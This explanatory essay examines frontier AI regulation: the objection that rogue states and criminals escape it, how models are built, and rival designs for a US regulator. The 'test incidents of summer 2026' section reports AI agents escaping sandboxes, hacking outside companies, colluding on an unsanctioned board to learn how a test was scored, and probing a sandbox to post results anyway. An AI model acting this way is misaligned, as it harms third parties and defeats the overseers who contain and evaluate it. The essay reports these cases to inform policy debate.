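# Regulators for frontier AI development, and the rogue states and criminals they cannot reach

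## What would be regulated, and what the objection says

Frontier AI regulation is law that governs how companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most of it is new. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. The United States Congress has several bipartisan bills before it but has passed none, so the states have acted first. *United States*, Tam's November 2026 survey of the rules, lists a California act that since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028. A developer is the organization that trains a model, not the people or firms that use it. Some proposals go further and would create a permanent public regulator with the power to test a model, or refuse it a license, before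 release.

A common objection is that such a regulator could not reach hostile governments, criminals or companies that move abroad. They would go on building or using dangerous systems, and only the law-abiding would slow down. Judging this objection requires some knowledge of how a model is developed, because a law can act at some stages and hardly at all at others.

### From chips to a released model

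A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights step by step in response to the model's mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

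Developers and their contractors first gather text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, which can include examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The developer then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. At this stage, a government can control who buys or rents the chips, restrict what data goes in, or require developers to report or get permission for training runs above some amount of compute (processing power, which such rules count in arithmetic operations).

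Pre-training yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is very useful. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and rewards good answers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. If that is roughly right, a rule that counts only pre-training compute now leaves out most of the work.

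Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, adding filters that block harmful requests and software that lets the model use tools, and decides who can use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet while the weights stay on its servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A law can require tests before release, restrict publication of the weights, or require incident reports afterwards. The timing matters because a developer can quickly withdraw access it sells but cannot recall weights it has published. A release test also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, about which policymakers and the public know especially little, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

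Selling access to a model also lets others copy some of its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing teacher, but it lets followers avoid part of the cost of development.

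### Rules on building and rules on use

The fullest recent statement of the objection is in *Regulating AI Development*, a June working paper by Steven Koonin (2026) for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, objects to controls on building AI, meaning the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of models. He accepts rules on use, which govern what people do with a finished model in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing. He thinks such rules are feasible and notes that many already exist. He complains that people who speak of "regulating AI" as a single project use the credibility of rules on use to win support for rules on building.

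The difference is mostly geographic. A lender in Ohio answers to American law no matter who built its model. A rule on building models protects people in Ohio only from models whose builders the regulator can reach, and models built elsewhere are still available over the internet. The problem is worse for smaller countries. At a meeting of the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee on December 1, 2025, Liberal member Abdelhaq Sari asked whether witnesses wanted to halt the development of these technologies or their use, given that most of the systems come from outside Canada (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025).

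A witness from Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already given the committee a reason to regulate both how AI is built and how it is used. He said that while people can still control a system, the law can regulate its applications and make companies liable for harm, because mistakes are reversible. If nobody could control a system once it existed, rules on its use would come too late, and only a rule on building it could help. The strength of this argument depends on whether one expects such systems, and Koonin's paper hardly discusses them.

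Building and using a model can overlap. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further is using one model and building another. The law could also target companies, rather than models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed overseeing the large companies that develop frontier models, much as American law oversees financial firms and insurers, because criteria for individual models go out of date quickly. This changes little for the objection, since foreign companies are as far out of a regulator's reach as foreign models.

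### The four claims

People who raise the objection tend to run several claims together. Koonin makes all four of these:

- The law misses the most dangerous actors.
- It handicaps those who obey.
- It drives work elsewhere.
- It gives false assurance.

Koonin writes that an international regime would "not constrain the actors whose behavior is of greatest concern". Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the Canadian committee, raised the same worry. He asked whether Canadians would just watch their adversaries proceed, and perhaps lack the tools to defend themselves, if Canada held back development and signed treaties while Russia or China stayed out.

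The handicap claim follows, because rules that slow compliant developers help their rivals. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made this claim in August 2026 about a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying, "China's gonna win if we do this."

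Supporters of regulation accept part of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier AI company Anthropic, asks for a law that would include speed limits on AI development. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In an earlier essay, which Qian quotes, he argued that if American companies slow down by more time than they are ahead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian calls this family of arguments the "but China" bundle. It is hard to use as a guide to policy because no lead ever seems to be large enough.

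The third claim is about displacement, where a rule causes risky work to move from regulated places to unregulated ones. Koonin compares AI labs with banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisor power over it. An AI lab that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". He cites no lab that has done any of these to escape a rule, so the claim is a prediction about incentives.

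Koonin argues that attempts at comprehensive control would give false assurance, "the illusion of safety without substance". The danger, presumably, is that legislators who believe they have dealt with the problem will spend less on other measures that might help.

A law that merely misses some actors is incomplete, as most laws are. To show that a regulator would be worse than none, a critic has to establish one of the other three claims.

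### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin thinks regulation faces three constraints that no drafting can remove. The first is verification, or checking that a party does what it says. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear programs because they need enrichment plants, reactors and special materials. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though companies that synthesize DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. With AI, he argues, inspectors would have nothing to check, because a data center for advertising differs only in degree from one that trains models, the methods are in the open literature, and weights can be sent across borders in seconds. The second constraint is self-interest. States sign agreements and defect when complying becomes burdensome, as he thinks they did on greenhouse gases from Kyoto to Paris, and AI brings military power as well as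 money. Open societies would comply in plain view, while authoritarian ones could choose whether to comply. The third constraint is the breadth of beneficial applications. Nuclear agreements required countries to give up a weapon, but restricting AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. Opponents would therefore include oncologists and farmers, and Koonin doubts that any government could hold out against them for long.

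Koonin's verification argument is weaker than he makes it sound, at least for frontier models. His example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cloud cluster, and he says that a bedroom can now be a laboratory. That is a fair description of running or altering a model somebody else built, but not of a pre-training run on tens of thousands of chips. One of the Conjecture witnesses told the House of Commons of Canada that data centers give governments some of the advantage they get from bulky uranium ore and conspicuous centrifuges. That advantage may be shrinking, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new ways of spreading training over many sites have already made some projects less dependent on large central facilities. Koonin still wants American labs to keep safety records that a government body can read.

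Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, had already answered this argument in 2023. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* responds to objections he kept hearing. In question 20, an imagined critic says that limits on open research would slow the good AI that people will need to defend against AI from countries and organizations that break treaties or never sign them. In question 21, the critic adds that it is too late to contain AI, that governments are too slow, and that it would be better to speed up. Bengio replied that secret projects would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, that governments can monitor and punish states that run them, and that the world should prepare defenses in case one succeeds anyway. He added that acting now can still reduce future harm, which is why climate activists carry on.

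### Who the outsiders are

An outsider here means any state, group or person that builds or uses dangerous AI and that the regulator cannot bind. There are roughly four kinds, and Bengio's guess about money and scientists fits some of them much better than others.

People who raise this objection usually have in mind a rival great power with its own AI rules, which in practice means China. An American regulator has no authority over a Chinese lab, but Beijing does. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how, on October 16, 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them in AI, to its export control list. It would ban the export of 14 and require licenses for the other 26, and it made exporters register in the meantime. Those rules govern who abroad may have the technology and do little to regulate how safely a lab trains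 a model. But the Chinese government can control its labs when it wants to, and other governments can negotiate with it. China also has deep scientific expertise, even if its models remain months behind American ones, on Qian's reading of the benchmarks.

A sanctioned state is in a different position. North Korea cannot lawfully buy the best American chips and has little trade left to threaten. It does have an intelligence service and territory that foreign police cannot enter. Koonin lists it with Iraq and Libya among the states that evaded nuclear inspectors for a time. Russia is also under heavy Western sanctions and has far greater resources.

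Criminal and terrorist groups rarely have hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run, but they don't need to train their own model. They can pay for access to one under a false name, download an open-weight model, or obtain a stolen copy. However, their members have to live somewhere, and the local police may arrest them.

Another kind of outsider is the company that hides or relocates its work. It may well begin as a covered developer, one large or capable enough to fall under the law, and become an outsider because of the law. It has more to lose than any other outsider, since its staff, investors and customers are often in the country it wants to leave. Hiding may be easier than moving, because a lab can train a model, use it internally and tell nobody.

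"Rogue state" is missing from this list because it is a political label for governments the speaker distrusts. Barrett went from Russia and China to "rogue states" in a single question. Later that day he asked about "rogue nations", and the lawyer Carole Piovesan spoke of nations whose AI systems are "offensive to our own principles", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. That description could fit a great many countries, depending on whose principles are used. From here on, "rogue state" means a sanctioned state that rejects outside limits on its AI work. China counts as a great power.

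A rogue actor is also different from a rogue AI. The actor is a person, a group or a government, while a rogue AI is a system that escapes its developer's control, and that developer may have obeyed every law. Bengio writes about both and allows that somebody could bring about a rogue AI unintentionally. The objection does not apply to an escape from the lab of a covered developer, where a regulator does have authority. The distinction also bears on what hostile governments should want. Conjecture replied to Barrett that countries can gain a great deal from a race as long as they can steer their systems, but that with superintelligence, AI that outdoes people at every relevant mental task, the builder loses control along with everybody else, whether it is Russia, China or the United States. If so, even a hostile government has a selfish reason not to build such a system, though it might not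 believe this.

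## Why a dedicated regulator, and what kind of body

Models got out of their developers' control several times in the summer of 2026. The developers in the best-known cases were large American companies, which a federal regulator could reach without any treaty or export control.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack practice targets inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have no route to the outside world. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that works through long tasks with software tools, escaped from one. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, to break into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on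 July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on July 21 and said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test. A brief investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

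On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, and its own assessment was that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

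*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes a smaller case, based on OpenAI's account. A model in internal testing had conflicting instructions about where to post some results, including one to use the code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox blocked internet access, so the model spent an hour finding holes in it and then posted the results anyway. OpenAI paused deployment of that model and built new safeguards.

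Companies ran these tests to check their models for dangerous abilities, as safety advocates ask them to. Some of the danger therefore comes from companies that intend to obey the law, so the claim that regulation misses the most dangerous actors is at best incomplete.

A regulator might not have prevented the break-ins. OpenAI's prototype was still in testing, so a rule about release would not have applied to it, and a law that required more hacking tests could have led to more accidents. To help in such cases, a regulator needs some authority over how companies run tests and use models internally. Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face said that the guardrails on American models had hampered its defense, and it contained the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

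### The argument for a regulator

The companies that ran the tests exposed other people to the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and it gives a company too little reason to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more month of testing costs a developer $200 million in delayed sales and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost everyone else $100 billion. That month is worth $1 billion to the public, five times what it costs. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion in damages, testing saves it only $100 million in expected damages, half the cost of the delay, so it has a reason to release the model on schedule.

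The same arithmetic shows the trouble with relying on liability alone, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent recommended to a House committee in September. He said the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. David Sacks similarly thinks existing product-liability and fraud laws are largely enough for now. Liability gives developers a reason to avoid accidents they could pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the damages would exceed what the company is worth. A court also can't award damages until someone has been harmed.

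People outside the company also have trouble seeing the danger. Outside evaluators now get access to a frontier model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. One of the three is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and another is a former chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal oversight published in June, acknowledges that policymakers can see little of how much AI is already speeding up AI research.

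Publishing more would help, but only so far. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's plan line by line. Khan notes that the developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact. An annual auditor would check whether the company had followed that framework. Khan proposes that companies file a full, confidential version with a regulator, which could check what the public version leaves out.

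Competition makes caution more expensive. The $200 million figure in the example above holds only if customers wait. If a rival releases a similar model during that month, some customers won't come back. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He thinks advances are outpacing people's understanding of the technology. OpenAI's pause shows that companies sometimes hold a model back, though that's easier when no customer is using it yet.

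A voluntary safety pledge among AI companies works only while everyone keeps it. If five developers promise an extra month of testing and one drops out, the other four are still delayed and now lose customers to the one that left, so each has more reason to leave too. Companies that coordinate may also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, but Bessent told Congress to refuse it. A binding rule solves both problems, since no company can leave and none has to negotiate with the others.

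A Chinese developer outside American law is in the same position as the company that left the pledge, so an American regulator would stop the race among American companies but not the international one. The objection from rogue states and rivals is strongest here, and the domestic case for a regulator does not answer it.

The reasons given so far support binding rules, which many agencies could enforce between them. The main reason for a single body is that so few people can do the work. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a top AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Evaluators also need very large computers, and for work on weapons they need security clearances and classified facilities. Health, transport and banking agencies would all be examining the same few models, so it makes little sense for each to assemble these resources separately. Khan counts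 roughly five frontier labs in the United States, few enough that a single team could know them all well.

The federal government has the beginnings of such a team in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. If one office holds all the expertise, a political dispute can disable it.

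A more practical argument is that Washington regulated frontier models in 2026 even without a dedicated regulator. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both models. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies thought the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas thinks the realistic alternative to a regulator is more of this improvisation, with no published standard and no regular way to appeal.

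### Why not use the agencies that exist?

The Trump administration wants Congress to leave AI regulation to existing agencies. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asks Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favors existing regulators with expertise in their own subjects, along with industry-led standards, and would bar the states from regulating AI development. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in September that AI regulation "should be use case and sector specific" because different agencies already oversee drone delivery, self-driving cars and medical diagnostics. His remarks are quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Launch 'AI Force,' Name AI 'Czar'*.

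This is sensible for most uses of AI. The people who certify medical devices, for example, know much more about diagnosis than a new AI regulator would. But sector agencies become involved when somebody uses a model in their sector, and neither training a model nor running a hacking test inside OpenAI is a medical, financial or transport use. The framework partly allows for this by calling on national security agencies to build enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, but it gives little detail on who could order a company to change anything.

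Existing agencies have acted after the fact. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a survey by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson opened an investigation into several AI companies after the summer's break-ins. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can punish a company that misled people about safety, but that is very different from checking whether a sandbox has an internet connection before a test starts.

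### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of an AI regulator worry about two effects of capture. Rules can become too weak, because the companies don't want to obey them, or too heavy, because the largest companies can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't.

The evidence for weakness comes mainly from finance. Several of the proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms,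 though by SLCG's count at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms that litigate over securities, but it is still striking that FINRA labeled none. Nguyen and colleagues see a closer parallel in credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

The opposite worry is that rules would entrench the leading companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety to build an anti-competitive "moat". Bessent told Congress that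 regulatory capture by the large labs would stop innovation.

An obvious reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would apply rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Khan doubts that exemptions solve the problem, because a startup would still meet a "tollbooth" once it became good enough to compete with the leaders. The burden would depend on what the regulator requires. An audit would be a small expense for a company already spending a billion dollars on research, but a long wait for approval could hurt it much more.

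Thomas takes nearly the opposite view to Anthropic. He wants startups that build new frontier models inside the system, because membership would give them votes on the rules, and he says taking part would cost little compared with computing at that scale. He would also have the government supervisor set the threshold rather than the members, since incumbents would set it to suit themselves.

A company can capture a regulator through its technical knowledge, without any money changing hands. OpenAI wants an institution that can update its standards as the technology changes. Khan replies that a body with that freedom is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", which will usually be a frontier developer. She wants the body to follow the ordinary process for binding rules, with public comment and stated reasons for each change. This process protects against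 quiet lobbying but slows every change.

### Slowness and political control

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei concedes much to people who distrust regulators. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. Amodei thinks the risks are now definite enough to regulate directly, and points to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed governments and banks.

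Even if he is right about the risks, the state may be too slow. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report. AI regulators would have to define "severe risk" and "loss of control", with no accepted way to measure loss of control. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a regulator should certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a certificate for a particular model soon goes out of date. They also want the regulator to say openly that its early evaluations are provisional.

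To limit delay, OpenAI proposes a deadline for the government's evaluation. If the government misses it, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this check would work only if the agency had enough staff to finish on time. A president or Congress that disliked the rule could defeat it without repealing it, by leaving the agency short of evaluators.

A government could also abuse the power to block a model. A president could use it to threaten a company whose products or politics he disliked. *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball in favor of a part of the March framework that asks Congress to stop officials from coercing AI companies over speech. Amodei would limit the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research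 that could make the other three worse. He also asks for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

Making an agency independent used to be the standard way to protect it from political control. Thomas says this no longer works because, since Trump v. Slaughter, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. This is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body whose board the president can't dismiss. A government supervisor would still oversee that board, and Thomas expects the supervisor to follow whichever party is in power. He would restrict the supervisor's edits to the body's listed subjects, require it to give reasons, and let companies go to court.

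A central body could also help the states it cannot regulate, because they could steal information from it. It would have early access to models from every frontier lab, so Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become "one of the world’s highest-value espionage targets". Brokerage inspections don't carry this risk because they don't produce information that a foreign army could use. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting levels of disclosure, from public ratings to classified details, before anyone makes the first classified finding. A small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community would tell evaluators what the government knows about threats so that they could design better tests, but the government would not write the tests. Keeping model weights on the developer's machines and having evaluators work there would also help, although a description of what a model can do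 would still be worth stealing.

### An aviation-style authority

The proposals differ most on who pays for the body, who appoints its leaders, who tests the models and who can block a release.

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs and can ground planes. A qualified third party would test each sufficiently large AI model for the four dangers he names, and the government could block or reverse a release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. According to Axios, he wants the blocking power to exist from the first day.

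Aircraft are an imperfect comparison because engineers agree on how to test a wing, and a plane changes little after it leaves the factory. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science" of assessment for frontier AI, and developers update their models constantly. An authority that must approve or refuse models will sometimes have to decide on poor evidence.

OpenAI's proposal avoids that problem by giving the government no veto. It would turn CAISI into a permanent institution with its own funding and a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official. Evaluation would be compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI could handle the work. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. This would greatly reduce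 secrecy but do less about competitive pressure, because a company that feared losing customers to a rival could still release a model despite CAISI's warning.

### An industry-funded body

Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the board would have an independent majority and include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Kahn reports that Bengio said he understood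 the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear roadmap to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Thomas, who says he proposed a similar body in April, describes in more detail how it would be governed. Member companies would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the government supervisor could veto the choice. He doubts that Turing Award winners are the right people for the job, which he thinks calls for judgment and a talent for adversarial oversight, more like that of an activist investor.

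A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution. The body's staff would audit companies from the selection of training data onward. Models that developers use only internally would also have to pass safety tests, so this version would cover systems like the OpenAI prototype. If the body failed to write a rule the supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could impose its own.

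Thomas agrees that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire and to move quickly. In practice, he says, Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million, and when it wants industry expertise and speed it sets up bodies like FINRA, as it has for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Nguyen and colleagues are less comfortable with industry money. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would not let AI companies fund any part of deciding what counts as safe.

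Such a body would also have some influence abroad. Kahn points out that a compulsory standard for the American market would bind foreign companies that want American customers, and that other countries might follow it, much as many rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about drugs. The standard would not affect a model that a government builds for its own army, because that government doesn't need American customers.

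### Bank-style examiners

Bank supervision offers another pattern. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones and covers its costs with fees from the banks. The president appoints its head with the Senate's consent. Examiners review how a bank manages its risks and can order changes, usually without waiting for it to launch a new product.

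Regular visits by examiners fit the summer's incidents rather well. OpenAI switched off safeguards, and Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about an internet connection. A visiting examiner might have noticed either problem, while a test of the finished model would have come too late. Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see things its way, but rotating them would reduce that risk.

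Examination also suits regulating companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie Endowment paper behind that idea, use OpenAI's o1-mini to show what goes wrong with rules about models. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, which was almost certainly below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Counting the operations is also difficult, because it is unclear whether a developer should include a failed training run that it restarted or the computing that produced artificial training data.

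Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The regulator could then examine things that testing a model can't reveal, such as how the company guards its algorithmic secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A spending threshold also has a gap, since a small firm could make somebody else's open-weight model dangerous for very little money. Rules about companies therefore work best for dangers that appear first at the frontier.

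### Licensed private evaluators

Ball goes further toward private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that a single central regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He proposes that the government instead authorize several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to join one. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers do with its models.

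Competition between certifiers could reveal which methods of oversight work, which nobody knows yet. It could also lead developers to shop for the most lenient certifier, as bond issuers could with rating agencies, though Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". The legal shield that rewards certification is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, the developer was already too careless when it faced damages of up to $10 billion, and the shield would lower the damages it faced for misuse by customers. The public would gain only if the certifier's standard was strict enough to make up for this weaker incentive to be careful. A developer could also decline certification and carry on, so the plan is weakest against the least careful company.

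Private evaluators can also work under a public authority that keeps the veto. Amodei's essay allows for this arrangement, which it calls "regulatory markets", and the arrangement avoids the problem of voluntary membership. Khan questions whether a new industry of evaluators is worth creating when there are only about five labs to assess. The government might assess them faster and more independently.

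### A cabinet department

The largest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose September bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Scientists would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

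A department would have a seat in the cabinet and be clearly accountable to voters. But it would also answer directly to the president, who could fire its head over a single decision. Unless Congress made exceptions, it would have civil-service pay scales and have to fight for its budget every year. Thomas designed his private body to avoid these weaknesses.

Cabinet rank doesn't by itself give an office power over companies. In October Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill for a Cabinet-level White House office on AI. The president would appoint its head and five deputies, and the Senate would confirm them, according to MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*. The office, modeled on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, would advise the president, watch for threats and coordinate other agencies.

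| Form | Who pays | Who appoints | Who tests | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style authority (Amodei) | Taxpayers, and developers if they hire private evaluators | The government | An agency or authorized private evaluators | The government |
| Stronger CAISI (OpenAI) | Taxpayers | The government | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | Only the developer |
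| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | The industry, through a levy on computing | Companies elect some governors, and the board chooses an independent majority | The body's own staff | The body, subject to appeals |
| Bank-style examiners | The companies, through fees | The president, with the Senate's consent | Examiners who work inside the companies | The agency |
| Licensed private bodies (Ball) | Developers that join | Each private body, with government authorization | The private body | Nobody, but it can refuse the legal protection |
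| Cabinet department (Sanders and Casar) | Taxpayers | The president, with the Senate's consent | The department | The department |

Congress could mix these arrangements. Bank supervisors take money from banks, but banks don't choose the head of the agency, so industry funding need not mean industry control. The source of the money matters less than whether a company can cut it off, or take it to a friendlier regulator, after a decision it dislikes. A compulsory levy with a government veto would prevent both, though a president could still abuse the veto.

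### What became of the Bessent proposal

For a few weeks in the summer, the FINRA model looked likely to win. Bloomberg reported on July 17 that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Eastland and Cook wrote that it was meant to satisfy both banks that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI companies that were tired of improvised controls. The plan didn't settle who would fund the regulator, what tests it would run or how involved the SEC would be. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's similar idea, and Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Even Sacks said it had merit and was better than direct government regulation, although by August he was mocking a "DMV for AI".

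The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the administration had circulated a draft executive order to set up a self-regulatory organization, but that the order had stalled. According to a September Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each spoke to President Trump against the plan. They were concerned about who would sit on the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create the body.

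Their objection is the capture argument again. They have interests of their own, since Meta and Musk's companies compete with those three developers and Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry. They may still be right about who might dominate the board, a question the plan had left largely undecided.

A voluntary agreement took its place. On September 29 the heads of several companies, including Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have internal teams check that the monitoring works, and to hire outside auditors. A committee of independent directors at each company would read the audit reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that it has no enforcement mechanism, and it doesn't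 appear to apply to the wider industry. A company can therefore leave it without legal penalty, a weakness that a regulator would remove.

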